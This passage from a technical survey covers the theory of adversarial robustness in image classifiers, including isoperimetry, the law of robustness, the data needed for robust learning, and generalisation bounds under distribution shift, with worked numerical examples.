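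Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

In 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million new ones. Yet using an attack that stayed on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs with varying amounts of data. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit.

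A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its units square their inputs, so after a suitable rotation its boundary is $\sum_i\alpha_iz_i^2=1$. It makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. For a typical point on the inner sphere, all the $z_i^2$ are small and the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, so values outside this range tend to average out. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, but the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. An attacker avoids this averaging by moving the point towards an axis where $\alpha_i$ exceeds 1.

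With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct values and made no errors, so fragility is not inevitable on this data set. But the theorem shows that a classifier with even a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors near most points, so robustness there requires almost perfect accuracy.

### Other distributions

The argument works for any distribution with concentration of measure, which means that almost all inputs lie close to any large region. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved this by expanding the error region twice. Suppose the error region contains 1% of inputs, and choose a distance $b$ large enough that over 99% of inputs lie within $b$ of any region containing at least half of them. Expanding the error region by $b$ must then reach at least half of the inputs. Otherwise, more than half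 would lie farther than $b$ from every error, and over 99% of all inputs would lie within $b$ of these faraway ones. That would leave less than 1% for the errors, which is a contradiction. A second expansion by $b$ therefore reaches nearly all inputs.

A bound by Shafahi and colleagues applies to inputs made of independent features, where distance is the number of features an attacker changes. For images with 10,000 independent, uniformly random pixels, it implies that if a classifier gets 1% of images wrong, an attacker can make it get 99% wrong by changing at most 304 pixels in each.

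Montanari and Wu point out that isoperimetry explains why adversarial perturbations are common but not why they are easy to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly explains the latter by describing attacks that find nearby errors in polynomial time when the features are independent.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, considered more realistic images, produced by a generator that turns a list of $k$ independent Gaussian numbers into a picture. If the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier, at least

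$$1-\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

of the images lie within $\eta$ of an image that the classifier puts in another class. For $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If $L=1$ and a typical image has length $\sqrt k$, that distance is 20% of the image's length for $k=100$ and 2% for $k=10{,}000$. What matters is the number of ways in which images can vary, and the number of pixels does not enter.

This theorem counts every change of answer, even when the change is correct because the nearby image belongs to the other class. Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. avoid this problem by measuring the distance to actual errors.

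### Natural images

Whether natural images obey isoperimetry is the main question for these theorems, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave it open. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result for classes of images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to a class, the share of that class that is misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of a different answer is at least

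$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest probability density in the class. Uniformly random images have $U=1$, and for them the bound is 99.97% at a Euclidean distance of 1, although opposite corners of the space are 388 apart when $d=150{,}528$.

Realistic classes have a much larger $U$. At $\varepsilon=10$ the bound becomes empty once $U$ exceeds about $10^{275}$. This sounds enormous, but a class reaches that density if it is uniform over images in which every pixel avoids just 0.4% of the brightness range. Such a class is not automatically safe, since the theorem applies again, after rescaling, to two classes that share the smaller range. But natural images also have strong correlations between neighbouring pixels, so they occupy a vastly smaller part of the space. Ambar Pal and others argued in 2023 that this kind of concentration, with the data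 packed into a small volume, is what allows robust classifiers to exist. (Despite the name, it works against concentration of measure, which requires the data to be spread out.)

Measurements on digits support this reply. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of handwritten digits and whose average distance from a digit was 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. Geometry therefore did not require the errors to be so close. Digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in others, so a region at the far end of one of those few directions can contain 1% of them and still be far from the rest. By contrast, the errors of the 60 networks trained on spheres were already about as far away as their error rates allowed.

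### Which claims of inevitability survive?

Daniely and Schacham note that adversarial perturbations are puzzling only because people solve the same tasks without this weakness. If people judged that half of all photographs contain an animal, and photographs obeyed isoperimetry as strongly as points on a sphere, then changing nearly any photograph by about 1% of its length as a vector could change how people label it. In reality, turning a photograph of a street into one of a cat takes a far larger change, which suggests that photographs do not obey isoperimetry this strongly. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs.

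This rules out strong isoperimetry for all photographs together, but not within each class. Gilmer's two spheres are well separated, yet each satisfies isoperimetry, and a law relating network size to robustness assumes isoperimetry only within each class. The evidence from human vision is also incomplete, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a person's visual system. People's resistance to perturbations made for networks does not rule out a small perturbation that would fool them.

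The claim that every classifier of natural images must be fragile therefore lacks support. Shafahi and colleagues call the general question "ill-posed" because every task has a limit on robustness that depends on the data and on how one measures a perturbation.

One result needs no assumption about natural images, because it concerns noise added to them. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a photograph's 150,528 values, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong. Because Gaussian noise obeys isoperimetry, at least half of the noisy versions lie within $0.1\times2.33\approx0.23$ of an error, whereas the noise itself has a length of about 39. Spread evenly, the extra change is about 0.0006 per value, which is far too small to see.

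Noisy images are a covariate shift for a network trained on clean ones, so failures under covariate shift and adversarial failures are connected in this case. Any classifier that makes errors under noise must also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of noisy images. To keep the nearest error at least 1 away from half of the noisy images, a classifier would need an error rate under this noise of less than about $10^{-23}$. Gilmer and colleagues also cite evidence that a network's accuracy under visible noise is related to the distance to its decision boundary.

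## Lower bounds on network size and data for robustness

Theorists have proved lower bounds on the network size and the number of training examples needed for robustness. A network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly, and no learning algorithm can find a robust classifier from too few examples. These bounds hold however the network is trained, so they do not depend on implicit bias.

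### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\tau$ on $n$ training examples. To get below $\sigma^2$, the model must fit some of the noise. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, satisfy isoperimetry and have a typical length of about 1, then with high probability the model's Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

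$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms.

CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images of dimension $d=3{,}072$. If we also ignore the factor $\tau/\sigma$, a model with one parameter per example has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. A score margin of 1 then guarantees a safe radius of at most 0.018. Lowering the bound to 1 takes $nd$ parameters, or about 150 million.

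The proof starts with a single function $f$ and labels that are coin flips, 1 or $-1$. The average value of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, $f$ is close to its average on most inputs, so the chance that it reaches the faraway label at a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. About half of the examples have that label, so the chance that $f$ fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a family of $N$ such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most

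$$N e^{-nd/L^2}=\exp\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big).$$

This is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Networks with $p$ parameters form an infinite family, but nearby parameter settings give nearly the same function, so the proof can replace the family with a fine grid for which $\log N$ is about $p$, up to logarithmic factors. So $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$. The argument works only if the size of the parameters is limited. Otherwise, a single enormous parameter could index a list of all the smooth functions one might need.

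The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost always at least 1 apart, so we can put a separate cone on each training input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\max(0,\,1-2\|x-x_i\|).$$

This function fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and takes $n(d+1)$ numbers to describe. Projecting the inputs onto a tenth as many dimensions cuts the number of parameters by nine tenths. It also shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, so the Lipschitz constant has to rise by the same factor, as the law predicts.

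The function is useless as a predictor because it outputs zero at almost every new input. The law therefore concerns how smoothly a model can fit its training data, and a model that meets the bound may still be inaccurate on new data.

### Estimates for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on the 60,000 MNIST digits, and called the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% when the networks reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and was about 95% at 3 million. With $d=784$, the law would require 47 million parameters, but digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives between 1 and 9 million parameters, which is closer to the experiments than the classical rule's one parameter per example.

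For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. By this estimate, a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. However, they also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would require only 560 million parameters. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

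The bound also depends on label noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite a figure of 3.3% for wrong labels in widely used data sets. If random errors flip 3.3% of labels in a two-class task, then $\sigma^2\approx0.13$, and a perfect fit has $\tau=\sigma^2$, so the factor $\tau/\sigma$ is 0.36. For data the size of CIFAR-10, this lowers the bound at $p=n$ from 55 to 20, and about 20 million parameters reduce it to 1. Without noise there is no bound, because the correct function may itself be smooth and simple. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that support early stopping in adversarial training.

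The formal theorem allows a mixture of several distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry, so it can cover classes that lie far apart. But its constants are too large for it to apply to small data sets. With ten components and 95% confidence, it requires over 700,000 examples. Sharper constants may be possible, but the theorem does not establish the figure of 150 million parameters for CIFAR-10, which is a rough guide.

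### Without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues proved a weaker law that holds for any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $\sqrt d$, so it stops constraining the network once there are about as many parameters as examples. They note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which agrees better with this bound than with a requirement of 150 million parameters.

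They also proved a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on the steepness of the fitted function, which holds for any number of parameters. Neighbouring points among $n$ points in the ball are typically within about $n^{-1/d}$ of each other, and noise gives some neighbours different labels, so a function that fits them has to be steep. For 50,000 examples the bound is about 224 in two dimensions, 3 in ten dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, so it matters only for data that vary in few dimensions.

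### Distance to the boundary

A Lipschitz constant can be a poor measure of a classifier's robustness because rescaling the outputs changes the constant, as it does a score margin, without changing the decision boundary. The original law avoids this problem by using squared error, which requires the outputs to match labels of a fixed size, whereas classification error has no such requirement. One steep spot far from the data can also make the constant large. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient.

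von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. Consider a finite family of $N$ classifiers whose risks are all at least $R^*$, with $\log N\ge n$. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the classifiers, any classifier whose training error is at most $R^*-\tau$ has an average distance of at most about

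$$\frac1\tau\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{nd}},$$

ignoring constants and a term of order $1/\sqrt d$. Networks stored on a computer do form a finite family. With 32 bits per parameter, $\log N$ is about $22p$, which is $p$ up to a constant. For CIFAR-10, the limit is again of order $1/55$ when $p=n$, and it reaches a constant when $p$ is about $nd$. This is a stronger conclusion than the original law, because it limits how far the inputs can really be from the boundary.

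For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is the average guaranteed safe radius, and rescaling the scores does not change it. A low upper bound on it does not prove that the network is fragile, because the true distances to the decision boundary can be much larger.

Their experiments used networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, trained until they fitted at least 99% of the training examples. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the decision boundary, measured with several Euclidean attacks, rose with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks showed a similar pattern. On MNIST, eight-layer networks at first became less robust as they got wider. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, compared with two for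 the widest, and longer training tends to increase margins. When every network was trained for seven passes, the distance rose with width across the full range of widths.

These results are compatible with the law but do not test it closely, because an upper limit can rise with network size without the distances rising too. The largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, yet the distances were already levelling off, so something other than this limit was probably restricting them. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the best classifier their design allows, although their test accuracy was only about 50%.

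They also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data while raising the variance, which weakens isoperimetry. As the networks got wider, the distance again rose and levelled off when the variance was low, but eventually fell when it was high. The benefit of size may therefore depend on the geometry of the data.

Even where the law applies, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. On clustered data, gradient training can produce a fragile network at any width. von Berg and colleagues cite work by Bombari and others showing that enough parameters give smooth fits in the lazy training regime, but not in a model that trains only the last layer on top of random features. Whether size is sufficient for classifiers under some suitable training method remains open.

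### From fitting to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust performance on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error. If a function has training error $\sigma^2-\tau$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ increases the error in each output by at most $L\varepsilon$. The robust training error is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\tau}+L\varepsilon)^2$. On new data, no function has a risk below $\sigma^2$, so the gap between robust risk and robust training error is at least

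$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\tau}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, a training error of 0.01 and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. This gap comes from fitting noise, not from perturbations, since the formula already gives 0.24 at $\varepsilon=0$.

More and colleagues then use the gap to derive lower bounds on $L$. The bound for the whole family of functions is still of order $n^{1/d}$, while the bound for functions with small robust loss also depends on the perturbation radius. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the paper does not show that larger networks have higher robust accuracy on new data.

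### Robust learning can need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many examples it takes to train a robust classifier, whatever its size. In their main model, the two classes have centres $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or $-1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one positive example can use it as the weight vector $w$ of a linear classifier. For a new positive input $x$, the score $w\cdot x$ is then about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is wrong less than once in a thousand times. But if an attacker changes each entry of $x$ by up to 0.5, the score can fall by about 20,000, which is half the sum of the absolute weights, so the attack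 succeeds on almost every input.

Multiplying each of 25 examples by its label and averaging the results reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1. The average score is still about 10,000, but its standard deviation is now about 700. The attack lowers the score by only about 5,800, so nearly every answer stays correct under attack. In general, when the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, and on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples are enough for robustness at a fixed radius.

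No other method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as always giving the same answer. In the proof, they draw $\theta$ at random. Given the sample, new positive examples then follow a Gaussian distribution centered at some vector $v$, and new negative examples follow the same distribution centered at $-v$. If no entry of $v$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $v$ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier learned from the sample can tell them apart.

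The attacker does not need to know which classifier the learner chose. This is another possible reason why perturbations carry over between networks. The theorem also applies when there is no attacker and a distribution shift moves each class by a fixed amount.

For some forms of data, a nonlinear classifier can be robust without extra examples. In a second model, every entry is 1 or $-1$ and agrees with the class centre slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each entry to 1 or $-1$, it undoes every change smaller than 1, and one example is enough. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

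With adversarial training, the 2018 networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but on test images their robust accuracy was 47%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 87%. On a larger set of house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. Both results suggest that the low robust accuracy was partly due to a shortage of data.

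More data helps in the Gaussian model because the learner averages the examples, which cancels the noise. By contrast, a larger $n$ raises the bound in the law of robustness, because the law assumes that the model fits the noise in its examples, and more examples mean more noise to fit.

### Which learning rules work

While the Gaussian model assumes one particular distribution, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied learning under any distribution. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every possible combination of labels. When this dimension is finite, choosing the classifier with the lowest training error is enough for ordinary learning. For robust learning, they found a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 for which this method and every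 other rule that outputs a member of the family fail.

A small version of their construction has 300 widely spaced points, all with positive labels. Each classifier is positive everywhere except at 100 isolated inputs, its flaws, which are each close to a different point. No two classifiers share a flaw. The data come from 200 of the points, and one classifier has no flaws near any of them. If the learner sees 100 of these 200 points and picks a classifier with no flaws near them, that classifier has flaws near 100 of the 200 unseen points. The learner cannot know which unseen points produce data. On average, about 50 of the 200 points that produce data have a flaw nearby, so the robust risk is about 25%.

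A majority vote of three different classifiers solves the problem completely, because no two share a flaw and so at most one is wrong at any input. This is called improper learning because the vote is not in the family. Montasser and colleagues proved that a suitable majority vote works for every family with a finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, although their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with that dimension.

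This is less of an obstacle for neural networks than it may appear, because a vote of several networks is itself a larger network. But it does show that low robust training error in a simple family does not guarantee low robust risk.

### Separated classes that are still hard

Universal approximation guarantees a robust network whenever the classes are separated, but the network may have to be enormous. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that ReLU networks of moderate size can classify well-separated training data robustly, but that low robust error on new data can require a size exponential in the input dimension $d$. Some separated data need far less; a linear classifier is enough for two distant clusters. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, a size exponential in $k$ is sufficient. Ignoring constants in the exponent,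 $e^k$ is about 22,000 for $k=10$ and about $10^{17}$ for $k=40$, so this size could be practical or prohibitive for photographs, depending on their effective dimension.

A network's limited size could also affect which features it learns. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that if the perturbed data are harder to fit than the original data, a network that minimises ordinary training error will learn simple features instead of more complex robust ones.

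Finding a robust classifier may also take too much computation, even if a small one exists and there are enough examples. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task with a classifier that withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn to do better than guessing on this task. The proof uses pseudo-random generators, which turn short random strings into longer ones that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random strings. An earlier paper, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), had proved hardness only for algorithms that use statistical averages of the data.

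Ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve on photographs, and a small change to the artificial task makes it easy there too. The change is to add one more input, equal to 0.01 times the label. A classifier that uses only this input is always right, but an attacker can reverse its answer by changing that input by 0.02. To withstand that change, a classifier has to use the other inputs, which no efficient algorithm can learn to do. So a task can be easy to learn and have a very robust solution, even though every efficient algorithm finds only a fragile one.

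There is no evidence, however, that photographs hide their robust features as thoroughly as a cryptographic generator hides its seed.

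## Generalisation bounds when the data distribution changes

A generalisation bound guarantees that a trained network's risk is below some number. The classical bounds assume that the training examples and the new data are independent draws from one distribution $P$. Even when this assumption holds, they are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. If the new data come from another distribution $Q$, the bound needs an extra term that more training data cannot shrink.

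### The Rademacher bound

Take classifiers whose outputs and labels are 1 or $-1$, and let the loss count mistakes. The Rademacher complexity of a family $F$ measures how well its members can fit coin flips:

$$\mathcal R_n(F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The complexity is 1 if the family can fit every labelling of the inputs, and near 0 if even its best member hardly beats chance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

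$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\mathcal R_n(F)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence it is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, whatever the network.

The complexity term comes from comparing a classifier's errors on the original sample with its errors on an imagined second sample of $n$ examples from $P$. Because both samples come from $P$, swapping an example in one for its counterpart in the other makes no difference on average. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin flip, which introduces the $\sigma_i$. If the second sample came from $Q$, swapping could change the average, so this step would not be valid.

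### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how large the complexity term is in practice. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes, compared with 85.75% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels without retuning.

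The complexity of such a family is close to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 100%. The bound is also the same for the good network and the useless one, because both have zero training error and the other two terms do not depend on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this rules out the idea that the networks actually form a simple family. A simple family would have a small gap between training and test error, so the high test error on random labels would have meant a high training error too. Explicit regularisation does not make the idea viable either, since weight decay and random cropping together raised the true-label accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

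Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that restricting $F$ to the networks that training on real data produces can fail as well. In their simplest example, each input has a signal part $2yu$, where $u$ has length $1/\sqrt n$, and a $k$-dimensional Gaussian noise part $\xi$ with an average squared length of 32. Training from zero weights with one gradient step per example gives a linear classifier with weights $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_i y_i\xi_i$ on the noise.

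On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the score margin, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{n/k}$. If $k=1000n$, that is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 new inputs. On a training input, the weights contain a copy of the input's own noise, which adds a further 32 to the margin. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input lowers the margins to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets the whole altered sample wrong. Yet Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample was exactly as likely as the original.

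A uniform bound has to hold, on nearly all samples, for every classifier that training might return. It must therefore cover a case where a classifier with almost no risk misclassifies the whole sample, so it cannot be much below 1. The noise weights also reduce robustness by shrinking the typical distance to the boundary from the best possible $2/\sqrt n$ to about $0.67/\sqrt n$, while leaving the risk almost unchanged.

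Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on random new points was small. (These are not adversarial perturbations, because the right answer changes.)

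Their theorem concerns training without explicit regularisation and two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the risk in either direction. But they also measured bounds based on the size of the weights for ordinary digit classifiers trained with a batch size of 1. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5. This mismatch was smaller with larger batches.

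### Bounds that use held-out data

The tightest recent bounds avoid measuring the complexity of the trained network. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of a simpler substitute model and adds the rate at which that model disagrees with the trained network on unlabelled data. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, its best bound was 17.36%, compared with $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent for a bound based on weight norms.

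In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the gap further. They trained a network on four fifths of the data and classified each held-out image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound is the sum of three rates, each with an allowance for sampling. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule was wrong on 5.7% of held-out images and disagreed with its own network on 1.8%. That network and one trained on all the data disagreed on 1.2%. The resulting bound was 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%.

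This bound is informative, but it is about three times the true error. Counting mistakes on the 10,000 labelled test images and applying a standard inequality gives a tighter bound of 5.5%, with 95% confidence. Bounds for language models are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small. The measured loss is 7.37 bits, and random guessing scores 15.62.

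### Reweighting the training examples

All of these bounds concern $R_P$, the risk under the training distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk in use as

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\big(R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big),$$

and the bracket is the extra term. Under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same, importance weighting can remove it. Let $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ be the ratio of the two input densities. Then

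$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

because multiplying by $w$ turns an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$.

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show daytime and 10% show night, and these shares are reversed in use. The weights are $1/9$ for day and 9 for night. A network with an error of 2% by day and 20% at night has a risk of 3.8% under $P$. Its risk under $Q$ is the weighted average $0.9\cdot\tfrac19\cdot0.02+0.1\cdot9\cdot0.2$, or 18.2%.

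Weighting the examples makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples carry most of the weight. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted examples give about as precise an estimate as $n/\mathbb E_P[w^2]$ ordinary ones, so the 50,000 photographs here are equivalent to about 6,200. With many inputs, even a small shift in each can make the estimate useless. Suppose there are 3,072 independent Gaussian inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. Then $\mathbb E_P[w^2]=e^{30.72}$, or about $2\times10^{13}$, and 50,000 weighted examples are equivalent to less than one ordinary example. In practice, one also has to estimate $w$, which is hard in high dimensions.

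Weighting may also have little effect on the trained classifier. Multiplying an example's exponential loss by 9 is equivalent to lowering its score margin by $\log 9\approx2.2$. On separable data, the score margins grow without bound under gradient descent, so a linear classifier still approaches the same maximum-margin direction.

If the training data include no night photographs, $p(x)$ is zero at inputs where $q(x)$ is not, and the weight is undefined there. The formula therefore cannot account for errors on inputs that $P$ never produces.

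### Source error, divergence and joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a bound that needs neither density ratios nor a fixed labelling rule. They compare the distributions only through the disagreements between classifiers in the family:

$$d_F(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in F}\big|P[h\ne h']-Q[h\ne h']\big|.$$

Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $F$ with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and let $\lambda=R_P(h^*)+R_Q(h^*)$ be that joint error. For every $f$ in $F$,

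$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\tfrac12 d_F(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

The proof uses the fact that if $f$ is wrong, then either $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree:

$$\begin{aligned}R_Q(f)&\le R_Q(h^*)+Q[f\ne h^*]\\&\le R_Q(h^*)+P[f\ne h^*]+\tfrac12 d_F(P,Q)\\&\le R_Q(h^*)+R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_F(P,Q).\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces a disagreement rate under $Q$ with one under $P$, which adds at most half the divergence. The third uses the fact that two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

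Here is an example with four possible inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in training | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probability in use | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correct label | − | − | + | + |

The family consists of cut-offs that label inputs "negative" up to some point and "positive" beyond it. Suppose training returns the cut-off between 1 and 2, which is wrong only on input 2. Its error is 0.05 in training and 0.25 in use. Two cut-offs disagree on a run of consecutive inputs. The run whose probability changes most is inputs 2 and 3, which goes from 0.1 to 0.5, so half the divergence is 0.4. The cut-off between 2 and 3 is always right, so $\lambda=0$ and the bound is $0.05+0.4+0=0.45$.

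Now suppose a concept shift makes the correct label of input 4 negative in use. The trained classifier's error in use rises to 0.5. The best joint classifier is still the cut between 2 and 3, but it now misclassifies input 4 in use, so $\lambda=0.25$ and the bound becomes 0.7.

Unlabelled inputs from $P$ and $Q$ are enough to estimate the divergence, but $\lambda$ depends on labels from $Q$. For large networks, the estimated divergence can also be uninformative, for the same reason as in the random-label problem. If a family can fit any labels on both samples, some pair of its networks agrees on every sampled input from $P$ and disagrees on every sampled input from $Q$. The estimated divergence then takes its largest possible value even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson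 (2023) evaluated existing bounds on image tasks and found them all vacuous. After they improved each bound with a data-dependent method, a version of importance weighting gave the tightest bound, provided that the two distributions overlap.

Some training methods try to shrink the divergence by learning features that look the same in both sources. This can raise $\lambda$, because removing the differences may also remove information a classifier needs to do well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that a smaller divergence can be insufficient when no classifier does well on both samples.

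### Why some assumption is necessary

Any better bound would still need an assumption about the labels. Zhao gives the standard argument. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur under $P$ but have probability $Q(A)>0$ in use, and suppose two worlds are identical except that every label in $A$ is reversed. The training data are the same in both, so a learner returns the same classifier, which misclassifies each input in $A$ in exactly one of the worlds. The two risks therefore sum to at least $Q(A)$, so one of them is at least $Q(A)/2$. For example, if half of the photographs in use show night scenes and none of the training photographs do, no bound can guarantee an error below 25% without an assumption about the labels.

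Unlabelled data from $Q$ do not help, since they too are the same in both worlds, but they can reveal that $A$ exists. Zhao describes a recent approach in which the learner may refuse to give a classifier when the new inputs fail a test. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that earlier definitions of concept shift also fail when one source produces inputs that the other never does. They redefine both kinds of shift by matching inputs across the two sources with optimal transport, and derive a bound that one can estimate from samples. By the two-worlds argument, estimating the concept shift still requires either labels from the new source or an assumption about them.

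### Adversarial perturbations as a worst-case shift

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the unknown $Q$ with a set $U$ of distributions and minimises the worst risk in the set:

$$\min_f\;\sup_{Q\in U}R_Q(f).$$

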